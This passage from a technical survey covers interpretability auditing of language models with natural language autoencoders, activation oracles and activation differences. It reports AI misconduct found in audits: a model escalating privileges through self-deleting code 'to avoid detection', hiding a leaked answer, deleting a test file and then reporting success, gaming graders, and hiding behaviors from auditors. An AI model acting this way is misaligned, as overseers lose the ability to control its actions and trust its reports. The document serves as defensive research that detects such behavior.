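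In a typical successful audit, the agent got the variant to show a quirk, read verbalizations across the reply, and found one that labeled the quirk as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to the motive behind it, but it did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

Even with an NLA, at least 85% of these audits failed. If runs were independent, ten runs of the agent with an NLA would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 26% without one. But most of the ten reports would still miss the root cause, so the auditor would need some way to recognize a correct one.

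The results with training data also favor the NLA less than they first appear to. When the agent had only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA "almost a distraction" in this condition. When the agent also had the post-training data, it mostly searched there, apparently because it expected misalignment to come from post-training, and it did worse. Better search instructions might therefore have helped as much as the NLA did.

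A developer auditing its own model usually has the training data. The NLA is more useful for finding a motive that no document describes, or to an auditor outside the company, who would still need access to the model's activations and a suitable NLA.

### How a permanent trait can appear in a verbalization

In the simplified model of the reward, a verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning a fact that is true of every activation. The variant's motive is supposed to be a permanent trait, so we need to explain why it appears in the verbalizations.

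One possible explanation is that the trait belongs to the assistant and is weak or absent when the model reads ordinary web text. Only about 5% of the training text for the Claude NLAs came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. If the variant's NLA used a similar mix and the trait were active only in transcripts, p would be 0.05 and the trait's average worth would be 0.05 × 0.95 × a², or about 0.05a². That isn't zero, but it is only about a fifth of the worth of an equally strong fact that is true half the time. Training an NLA only on transcripts would not reward it for mentioning a trait that was equally strong in all of them.

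However, the AR may be able to reconstruct the activation even if the verbalization doesn't state the trait. If the verbalization shows that the text is a chat, the AR can add whatever component the variant's chats have in common. Mentioning the motive is then rewarded only if the motive's component varies within chats, for instance by being stronger where a bias is about to affect the reply. Such mentions cluster at the start of the assistant's reply, which is consistent with this explanation.

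Another explanation is that the AV, which started as a copy of the variant, wrote about the Oxford study using knowledge in its own weights and little information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say NLA training drew out the variant's latent knowledge, which leaves open how much of that knowledge came from the activation. The NLAs at two thirds of the model's depth presumably started from the same weights but did not produce reward-model terms, which is some evidence against pure recall.

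A more direct check would use the variant's NLA to read activations from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 on the same prompts. If the verbalizations still mentioned reward-model bias, the AV would be supplying it. The Taboo experiments used a similar control.

The choice of starting model also matters for production audits. Anthropic's NLAs for its frontier models typically start from a snapshot of the model taken before or soon after reinforcement learning begins. If the model acquires a trait after that snapshot, the AR can't supply it by default, but the AV has not been trained to describe it. These NLAs appear to work on other versions of the same model, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

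### Fourteen hidden behaviors in Llama-3.3-70B

Success on one model organism can't show how an NLA will do on other hidden traits. AuditBench is a set of 84 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalty or emotional bonding. AuditBench trains each behavior in two ways, from example transcripts or from synthetic documents. Some versions are also trained to resist auditors, either by supervised fine-tuning or by KTO, a method that learns from examples marked as good or bad.

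One researcher applied an NLA to all 84. The judge could not read a full verbalization for every token, so the researcher compared choosing the tokens whose activations the AR reconstructed best, choosing those it reconstructed worst, and choosing at random. One version of the test used verbalizations from single exchanges, and the other used verbalizations from multi-turn conversations designed to provide stronger evidence of the behavior.

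Random tokens gave the best results in single exchanges, while the worst-reconstructed tokens did best in longer conversations. A large reconstruction error means the AR could do little with what the AV wrote, but it could also mark a place where the hidden training changed the model, since an NLA trained on the original Llama should have trouble reconstructing whatever that training added. Spaces and punctuation also reconstruct badly, for reasons unrelated to the hidden training, so it might work better to choose tokens where the error is larger than it is for the original Llama on the same text.

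With the worst-reconstructed tokens, the score in single exchanges was 0.40 for models with no training against auditors, 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.00 after KTO. In the longer conversations, it fell from 0.18 to 0.08 after KTO. If the judge was choosing one of 14 behaviors, guessing would score about 0.07, so 0.08 is barely above chance. But three behaviors never detected in single exchanges scored between 0.16 and 0.34 in the longer conversations, probably because they appear only in particular situations.

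The collapse after KTO is worrying because an NLA should work even when a model resists questioning. The researcher suggests that KTO changes the activations at the tokens where the behavior had been visible. Alternatively, the verbalizations may have mostly described behavior that was visible in the replies until KTO removed it. A judge that read only the replies would help tell these explanations apart.

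The trial's task also differed from the Haiku audit's. The judge had the list of possible behaviors, which a real auditor would not have, but it could not question the model or decide where to look next. The researcher made only five runs per model and warns that some scores may be noisy.

### Tracing odd behavior in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The clearest success came with early versions that answered some English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the verbalizations of five such transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The verbalizations regularly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

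In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the verbalizations before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very weak cues. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

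This is a strong check because the examples exist whether or not the NLA works. It doesn't prove that the examples caused the behavior, which would require training a version of the model without them. It also doesn't show that the NLA was necessary, since Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude models given only a description of the behavior often guessed the published cause. Still, the verbalizations gave the researchers a reason to look for these examples.

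In a related case, a correct explanation was too narrow. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the right answer to a math problem, such as 24, and then repeatedly wrote a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers suspected that it had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and NLAs helped them trace the behavior to the model's training data. But in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic reports the same problem elsewhere, including in variable names in code, and concludes that memorized sequences in general can cause it, whether or not the training answers were wrong.

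To study the case of the rigged tool that returned 492 instead of the correct 491, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on its own earlier result.

The graphs support the claim that Opus 4.6 had calculated the answer in advance. Whether it planned to deceive the user is harder to determine. The verbalizations mentioned deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That is plausible, but it relies on the absence of earlier mentions, and NLAs often omit facts that an activation contains.

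### Cover-ups and imagined graders in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview found more serious behavior. In one session, an earlier version of the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run the code with privileges the model was not supposed to have. It also designed the code to remove itself. The code included a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but a verbalization described the self-removal as "cleanup to avoid detection".

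Anthropic compared the verbalizations with SAE features. Features related to strategic manipulation were active during the cleanup, and one for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the code. SAEs don't share the AV's training or tendencies, so their agreement is useful evidence. However, both tools may be responding to code that only looks malicious, and neither proves that the comment was a false excuse.

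In another session, the model saw the answer to its task because a search was accidentally too broad. It used the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. The verbalizations described the model as avoiding suspicion, but the model had already written in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The verbalizer corroborated the transcript, but an auditor who read the transcript would have found the problem without it.

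The verbalizations added more in two cases where the model appeared to be thinking about how its work would be graded. In one, the model was told to complete a task without macros but used them anyway, and it put an unused variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Verbalizations at that variable described it as a signal to possible checkers and a trick to hide what the code did, though the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

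In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. About 10% of the verbalizations described reasoning about a grader, including a worry about being penalized for deleting tests.

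In the SAE check of the deleted test, a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. It trusts the verbalizations anyway because they mentioned grading so often, and suspects that its SAEs had not learned the relevant feature. But repetition is weak support, and the mentions of grading could partly reflect the prompt, which said that most of the reward would come from making the tests pass.

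Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in either case. In the deleted-test case, an auditor could check this by removing the sentence about reward from the prompt and seeing whether the model still deletes the file.

### Grader awareness across a training run

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published three weeks after the NLA paper, describes a first attempt to measure how common a behavior is, which striking transcripts can't show. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens from the assistant's turns in each episode. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each verbalization described reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric.

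In around 5% of episodes, the classifier found such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Another classifier looked for cases where the model adapted its behavior to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended, and found them in 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading.

Anthropic doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. It suggests that 5% could be too low, since 50 tokens are a small part of each episode. The rate could also be too high. If one hit flags an episode, and one in a thousand verbalizations mentions a grader by mistake, 50 verbalizations will produce at least one false mention in about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the awareness wasn't simply an artifact of the NLA, but the card doesn't describe those experiments.

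Researchers could measure the error rate by running the same pipeline on text where the model is very unlikely to think about a grader, such as long fiction from the pretraining data. Replies to real users would be closer in style, but the model might still think about graders there out of habit.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) also describes substantial rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders that the model does not always put into words. Its analyses of the model's internals found that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. These results suggest that measurements taken during training can't substitute for measurements of real use.

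### Whether the model suspects a test

Developers simulate dangerous situations to test how a model behaves in them. If the model suspects a simulation, it may behave better than it would in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is hard to measure when the model doesn't mention it.

One of these simulations tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In a transcript where Opus 4.6 chose not to, its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but a verbalization read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

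Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, excluding tool calls. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader marked at least one of its verbalizations positive.

The grader had to distinguish a reference to a test from a description of the task. For example, it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness of being tested, but did not count a verbalization about methodically analyzing code. Two of the researchers checked 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

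#### Results on evaluations and real conversations

More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

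The researchers also looked at 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Two of them (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate noise level, so they set the threshold at 5%. But with only two positives in 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so rates just above 5% are weak evidence of awareness, though a rate of 26% is harder to explain as noise.

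These percentages also depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. The table shows how a small share of positive verbalizations can lead to a large share of transcripts being counted as aware, assuming the positive verbalizations are spread evenly and at random.

| Verbalizations that mention a test | Chance of at least one in 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 92% |

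If mentions of a test were spread evenly over all SWE-bench transcripts, a rate of 26% would require only about 0.6% of verbalizations to contain one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the counting rule is arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

#### Making the model more or less suspicious

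Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion of being tested and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly. The comparison of evaluations with real use was one such test. In another, they steered Opus 4.6 toward or away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations. The steering vectors came from the difference in activations between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a similar one that does not. Steering toward awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it.

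This shows that the AV can read a component related to testing. But the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the AV may just have been describing what they had added. Steering only at earlier layers, and subtracting what remains of the added vector before the AV reads the activation, would be more informative. Any effect that persisted would then have to come from the model's own processing.

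The researchers also asked Claude to rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

The rewriting avoids the problem with steering, but it also removes visible signs of a benchmark, such as lettered answer options. A verbalization may mention a benchmark because the text looks like one, even if the model has not concluded that it is being tested. Mentions of a "safety evaluation context" are better evidence of suspicion than mentions of a question's format, so reporting the two separately would help.

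Asking the model afterwards whether a transcript came from an evaluation would take much less compute than using the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still prefer the NLA, partly because asking lets the model combine clues that it had not combined while responding. The activation verbalizer sees only one activation, which limits how much it can infer.

#### A suspicion that the NLA missed

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA detected awareness on this test less often than the model wrote about it. The responses were thousands of tokens long and mentioned the suspicion only briefly, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss that passage.

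The researchers also looked at tokens right next to the written suspicion, and those verbalizations did not mention it either, so reading every token might not have been enough. This is one of the few cases in which an auditor can be fairly sure what the NLA should have found, and the NLA missed it. An auditor should search the transcript for stated suspicion first and use the NLA as a supplement.

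#### One reading at the start of each turn

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic verbalized one activation per turn, taken at the colon after the word "Assistant" that introduces the reply. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned a test or monitoring, it found that 7.6% of turns from its automated audits showed evaluation awareness, most of it unstated, and 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of real Claude Code sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed evaluation awareness.

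These rates are easier to interpret because each turn is read only once, which leaves one chance of a false positive. The difference between audits and real use is also very large, but the audits contained much stranger situations, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace whose customer asks for enriched uranium. A reader who saw only that conversation might also call it a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false positives may be more common in high-stakes real conversations. The best comparison would therefore be with equally unusual real conversations.

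As an independent check, Anthropic built a linear probe from prompts that described the situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizations. Anthropic has more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, but the weak correlation means that at least one method is often wrong or that the two measure different things.

The measurements also rely on Claude at nearly every step. Claude wrote the starting summaries for the Opus 4.6 NLA, the AV began as a copy of Claude, and Claude judged the verbalizations. If Claude models tend to interpret unusual prompts as tests, the AV and the judge may share that tendency. Checking the judge by hand can't reveal this bias, because it tests only whether the judge reads the AV's words correctly.

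A model's suspicion that it is being tested seems to affect its behavior. When researchers suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, misaligned behavior increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with misuse. But scenarios in which the verbalizations showed a lot of awareness did not have noticeably different alignment scores from the others. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to test a model under more realistic conditions, but auditors can't infer from it how much worse the model would behave in them.

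### What wider coverage would cost

The NLAs for the Claude models generate about 500 tokens per activation, several times as many as the open ones. Fifty readings of a transcript produce about 25,000 tokens, and reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million. If the study of Opus 4.8 covered 20,000 episodes, it needed a million verbalizations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run NLAs on every token of a production training run, though SAEs or linear probes might require little enough compute.

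Reading only the start of each turn took about 2,700 readings for the 465 Claude Code transcripts, compared with the 23,250 needed for 50 per transcript. This approach also suits audits of an assistant's motives, since the start of a turn often contains information about the coming reply. But it misses anything the model represents only later in the turn, such as the thoughts about a grader that followed the deletion of the test file.

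An auditor could also use a tool that needs less compute to choose where to apply the NLA. For example, a probe or an SAE could scan every token for signs of deception or testing, and the NLA could then verbalize the activations at the highest-scoring tokens. This would find more cases with the same compute, but only of problems that the probe or SAE can detect. To find unexpected problems, the auditor should reserve part of the compute budget for random tokens, which also provide an unbiased estimate of how often a subject appears in the verbalizations.

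## Changes that direct a verbalizer towards what the auditor wants

An auditor who chooses tokens well still has no control over what the AV writes about them. Researchers have tried to gain some control by adding a question, changing the activation before the AV reads it, or changing the reward.

### Asking a question

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their question-answering models on about a million examples of three kinds:

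- questions about the instructions a model has received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- prediction of up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations

The answers all come from the text, so writing the training data doesn't require knowing what an activation contains. Training took 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. Reinforcement learning for the NLA on Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model, took about 576 H100 GPU-hours.

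Their hardest test used 20 Taboo copies of Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the copies' training data, which should make each copy's secret word harder to find. The oracle received one direct question and the activations from a prompt that tried to extract the word. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, which is a model trained further on a narrower set of examples.

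At that rate, four in five answers are still wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess because they were never trained to express uncertainty. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles for the open models named details such as a favorite food about 14% of the time, although the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly.

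#### The question as a cue

An auditor can use a question to direct the oracle to the relevant part of an activation that contains a lot of information, but the question also suggests an answer. "What secret word is the model hiding?" presupposes a secret, so an oracle that always answers will name a word even if the model hides nothing. An auditor can ask the same question about the original model to see which words the oracle produces anyway.

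In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace some of the guessing to the training questions. Many are about prompt details that may not be recoverable from the activations, in which case the oracle can only make a plausible guess. For the replacement data, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that could not be answered from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. This change helped more than any other in their recipe, including reading five neighboring layers at once.

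They also recommend asking the same question several times. On a Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers per case and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed on it, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had one. An auditor may find 18 correct answers out of 19 more useful than 47 out of 100 with no way to tell which 47 are correct. Agreement doesn't protect against a consistent bias, though. An oracle that favored "book", as the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA did, could answer "book" all ten times.

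Oracles based on Qwen models also tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. This gave one oracle an accuracy of 50% on a sycophancy test, no better than guessing. But the oracle leaned further towards "Yes" when the correct answer was yes, and ranking cases by that leaning gave an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues conclude that earlier reports of near-chance results on such tasks largely reflect this habit of answering "No". To use the leaning, an auditor needs other cases to compare it with, since a single "No" is weak evidence.

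The order of the options can also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an oracle test of whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results. In an invented example, the oracle scores "evaluation" 3 points above "deployment" in one order and 1 point below it in the other. The average is a 1-point lead for "evaluation", but an auditor who tried only one order would see either a strong lead for "evaluation" or a slight lead for "deployment".

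Rewording also matters, by about 10% for the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built from an NLA's AV. Those oracles did not reliably benefit from NLA training beyond the warm start, but Bauer and colleagues expect NLAs to become better preparation for oracles than predicting nearby text. They suggest writing training questions about topics that recur across many verbalizations of one activation. They haven't tested this, and it would turn recurring false claims into training answers.

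### Subtracting what two models share

Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's revealed the secret words of most Taboo copies, and it can also show an auditor how other kinds of fine-tuning changed a model. It might even expose a permanent trait, which the reconstruction reward does not reward an AV for mentioning. If fine-tuning adds the same component to every activation, most of the difference will be that component.

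Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning does leave such a component (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), puts each average into a fixed prompt to see which tokens the model predicts, and also adds it to the model's activations while the model writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the average added to its activations, the model responded to a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

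An agent received these results and could also send five prompts to each model. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent with 50 prompts and no access to activations did so for 39%.

#### Why real cases may be harder

In each of these model organisms, all the training examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues removed the constant component, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of those three became better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore looks like a form of overfitting.

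For models trained on false facts, adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, so the traces may be fainter partly because the trait itself was weaker. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

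Subtraction should work best when the last stage of training was narrow. A developer's final training usually mixes many tasks, so a trait it instills may leave a much weaker trace than the traits in most model organisms. Minder and colleagues could still identify a narrow final stage when they compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before chat training, so a large amount of other training in between doesn't necessarily hide it.

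#### How NLAs compare on differences

Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared four ways of auditing the three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. An agent read each tool's output and wrote a hypothesis, which a grader scored from 1 to 5. To score a 2, the hypothesis had to identify either the subject of the training or the fact that the advice was bad. Higher scores required both.

| Harmful training | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Conversation only |
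|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The NLA did better than conversation alone, even though the agent that relied on conversation could send five prompts to each model and the others sent none. But the NLA came last among the tools that read activations, partly because the subtraction did not remove the labels for genre and format. A difference also lacks the component that all ordinary activations share, so it is unlike any input the AV was trained on. The oracle's scores vary the most, and with three copies, its lead over the NLA depends heavily on the financial copy.

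Karvonen and colleagues had run the same kind of audit on fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with ordinary chat as half of the training data. Both the oracle and ADL averaged about 2. These lower scores are consistent with mixed data weakening the traces, although the base models also differ.

Subtraction requires the original model and an NLA that can read the fine-tuned one. Any trait that the original already had will cancel along with the genre. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the original's NLA usually reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned copies about as well as the original's own. The exceptions were the Taboo copies of Llama-3.3-70B, whose FVE fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts about the secret word, and a Qwen model with trillions of tokens of further training, mostly on code, for which the NLA was useless. They recommend first measuring how far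 fine-tuning has moved the activations, which takes little compute. A large shift is a warning, but it doesn't always mean the NLA will fail, since Gemma-3-27B's activations moved a long way with little loss of FVE.

### Rewarding the right answer

Unlike a question or a subtraction, a second reward for correct content can change what the AV has learned to write. Researchers can add this reward only if they can tell which content is correct.

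Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for secret words. They continued training two of the released NLAs on activation differences and added a bonus of 1 whenever a verbalization contained the right word, which is much larger than the typical reconstruction error of around 0.15. Six Taboo copies supplied 30% of the training examples. The rest were word analogies, included so that the AV would keep its more general skills.

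On seven copies with other secret words, the Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. It rarely named another copy's word, so it had learned to read the differences better, not just to mention more nouns. On Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

GRPO can learn from the bonus only if some of the eight descriptions of an activation contain the word and others don't. This may be why tokens whose descriptions never revealed a word before the extra training still didn't reveal one afterwards. On Qwen2.5-7B, words about concealment became less common, by 9 percentage points on average and by 56 at the token with the largest drop. An auditor would learn the word more often but would less often learn that the model was hiding it. On Gemma, words about concealment became more common, so the extra training doesn't always have this drawback.

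This approach requires model organisms with known secrets. No one has tested whether training on secret words would help an AV name a concealed motive, and a motive is harder to score by matching words than a secret word is.

#### A judge that checks claims against the text

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy more generally. They took NLAs that had finished their 500 iterations and continued training for another 50 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. For each activation, the judge saw the text up to that token, four sampled continuations, and a group of verbalizations in random order. It scored each verbalization from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims earned the most, wrong details cost the most, and claims that the judge couldn't check counted for nothing. For a score of s, the added reward was

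0.0213 × (s − 5) ÷ 4

so each extra point was worth about 0.005. In Denamganaï's measurements on a different NLA, one wrong word raised the reconstruction error by only about 0.0008. If the two rewards are on the same scale, a single point from the judge outweighs that error more than six times over.

Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was in the test with planted concepts, where the verbalizations revealed the added concept less often.

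The judge's limited view may explain this loss. When researchers add a vector for volcanoes while the model reads a page about tax law, a correct verbalization mentions volcanoes even though the page doesn't. Training included no such cases, and a volcano in a training verbalization of a tax page was almost always made up. The AV may therefore have learned to leave out content that doesn't fit the text, which is sometimes what an auditor is looking for. This explanation is incomplete, because the Taboo words are also missing from the text and their recovery did not clearly fall.

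#### How accuracy turns into vagueness

When Bazzani and Mossing applied supervision throughout training instead, false claims also fell, but the verbalizations became vague. The ordinary NLA had placed the Korean program's event at two universities that the text never names. The supervised one dropped the false names, but its description, "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", would fit many other texts.

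The judge reverses the incentive to guess. In the Korean king example, a name that was right one time in four still helped reconstruction on average. If the judge adds one point for a right name and subtracts one for a wrong name, the same guess loses half a point on average. The AV then does best by omitting any detail it gets right less than half the time, including details that would have given an auditor a lead.

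Denamganaï points out that a verbalizer can earn any reward for truth alone by saying nothing of substance, since "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. He measures how informative a claim is by the negative logarithm of the share of activations for which it is true. With base-2 logarithms, a claim true of every activation scores 0, and one true of one in a thousand scores about 10. Bazzani and Mossing instructed their judge to give vague statements almost no credit, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent vagueness over a long run. In the 50-iteration version, vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

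### Objectives that nobody has shown to work

A reward could instead compare a true claim with a false one that is equally specific. A vague description would gain nothing from this, because it fits both. Denamganaï proposes adding such a term to NLA training but has not tested it. A common form, adapted to verbalizations, is

extra loss = max(0, γ − s(true) + s(rival))

where s is the cosine between the real activation and the AR's reconstruction from a description. The loss disappears once the true description beats its rival by the margin γ.

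In his example with "trademark" and "copyright", the two reconstructions lie about 22.00 and 22.06 degrees from the activation, so their cosines differ by only 0.0004. With a margin of 0.02, chosen here for illustration, nearly the whole loss would remain, and training would push the AR to treat the two words differently. The AV would then have a stronger incentive to choose the right word.

The difficulty is finding descriptions known to be true. The AV's own verbalizations are unsuitable, because training on their false claims would teach the AR to prefer one made-up claim to another. A judge with the transcript could reliably label text facts, but auditors need the least help with those. Labels for encoded facts would have to come from model organisms.

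The AR might also learn a shortcut. If the AV wrote all the true descriptions and an editing model wrote all the rivals, the AR could separate them by style, so the same model should write both.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried something related in one version of their training on secret words, subtracting 0.5 for each secret word from another training copy that appeared in a verbalization. This did not improve results on the validation copies. That is weak evidence against the proposal, because the penalty acted only on the AV, and the secret words were as different as "clock" and "moon", so the AV seldom confused them even without the penalty.

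#### Weighting errors by their effect

Bazzani and Mossing call for objectives closer to what auditors need but don't settle on one. A natural candidate would weight each reconstruction error by how much it changes the target model's behavior. In a hypothetical version, the training program would replace the real activation with the AR's reconstruction, run the target model's remaining layers, and penalize the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

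This would help with small facts that strongly affect the model's output, such as the first digit of an answer. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9, and a reconstruction that lacks the digit lowers this to 0.1. If the same other digit has the remaining probability in both cases, the KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.8. The penalty would be large even if the digit contributed almost nothing to the length of the activation.

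A reward based on the next token would encourage the verbalizer to write about the next token, which verbalizations already do at length. The verbalizer would earn little for mentioning the target model's suspicion that it is being tested, which may change a decision hundreds of tokens later but have almost no effect on the next token. Measuring effects over whole replies would address this, but the target model would have to write several replies for every description, and training compares thousands of descriptions per step. Even then, describing a hidden aim would earn no reward if the aim stayed inactive on the training texts.

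### An open reading, a targeted question and a check

With current tools, an auditor can use an NLA to find a subject, an oracle to narrow it down, and a method that doesn't read activations to test the result. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a support assistant, and an auditor with access to both versions suspects nothing in particular.

The open reading should come first, because any question the auditor writes before it would reflect what they already expect. The auditor could verbalize ordinary activations, and differences in activations between the two versions, at several tokens, including some before the user's message. They should compare the results with those for an unrelated fine-tuned model, which would reveal labels and stock words that appear regardless of the model. Suppose mentions of discouraging refunds remain after these are set aside.

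The auditor can then question an oracle, starting with a question that doesn't contain the suspected answer, such as "What does the assistant want the customer to do?" Next, the auditor can ask directly about refunds, and ask the same question about cancellations, upgrades and complaints. If the oracle leans towards "Yes" equally for all four, it is probably responding to the form of the question. The auditor should also ask about the original model, since a tendency that appears equally in both models did not come from the fine-tuning.

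Agreement between the NLA and the oracle would still be limited evidence. Both start as copies of closely related models and read the same activations, so they may share a mistake. The auditor can test the claim against behavior by sending the same 200 complaints to both versions of the model and counting how often each mentions that a refund is available. If the fine-tuned version mentions it much less often, the finding no longer depends on either tool.

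If the counts are equal, the claim may be false, or the behavior may need a trigger that the complaints lacked, such as a large order. The auditor can look for features shared by the conversations where the verbalizations mentioned refunds, then write new complaints with those features. If the company shares the fine-tuning data, the auditor can also test the claim by searching the data for examples that avoid refunds.
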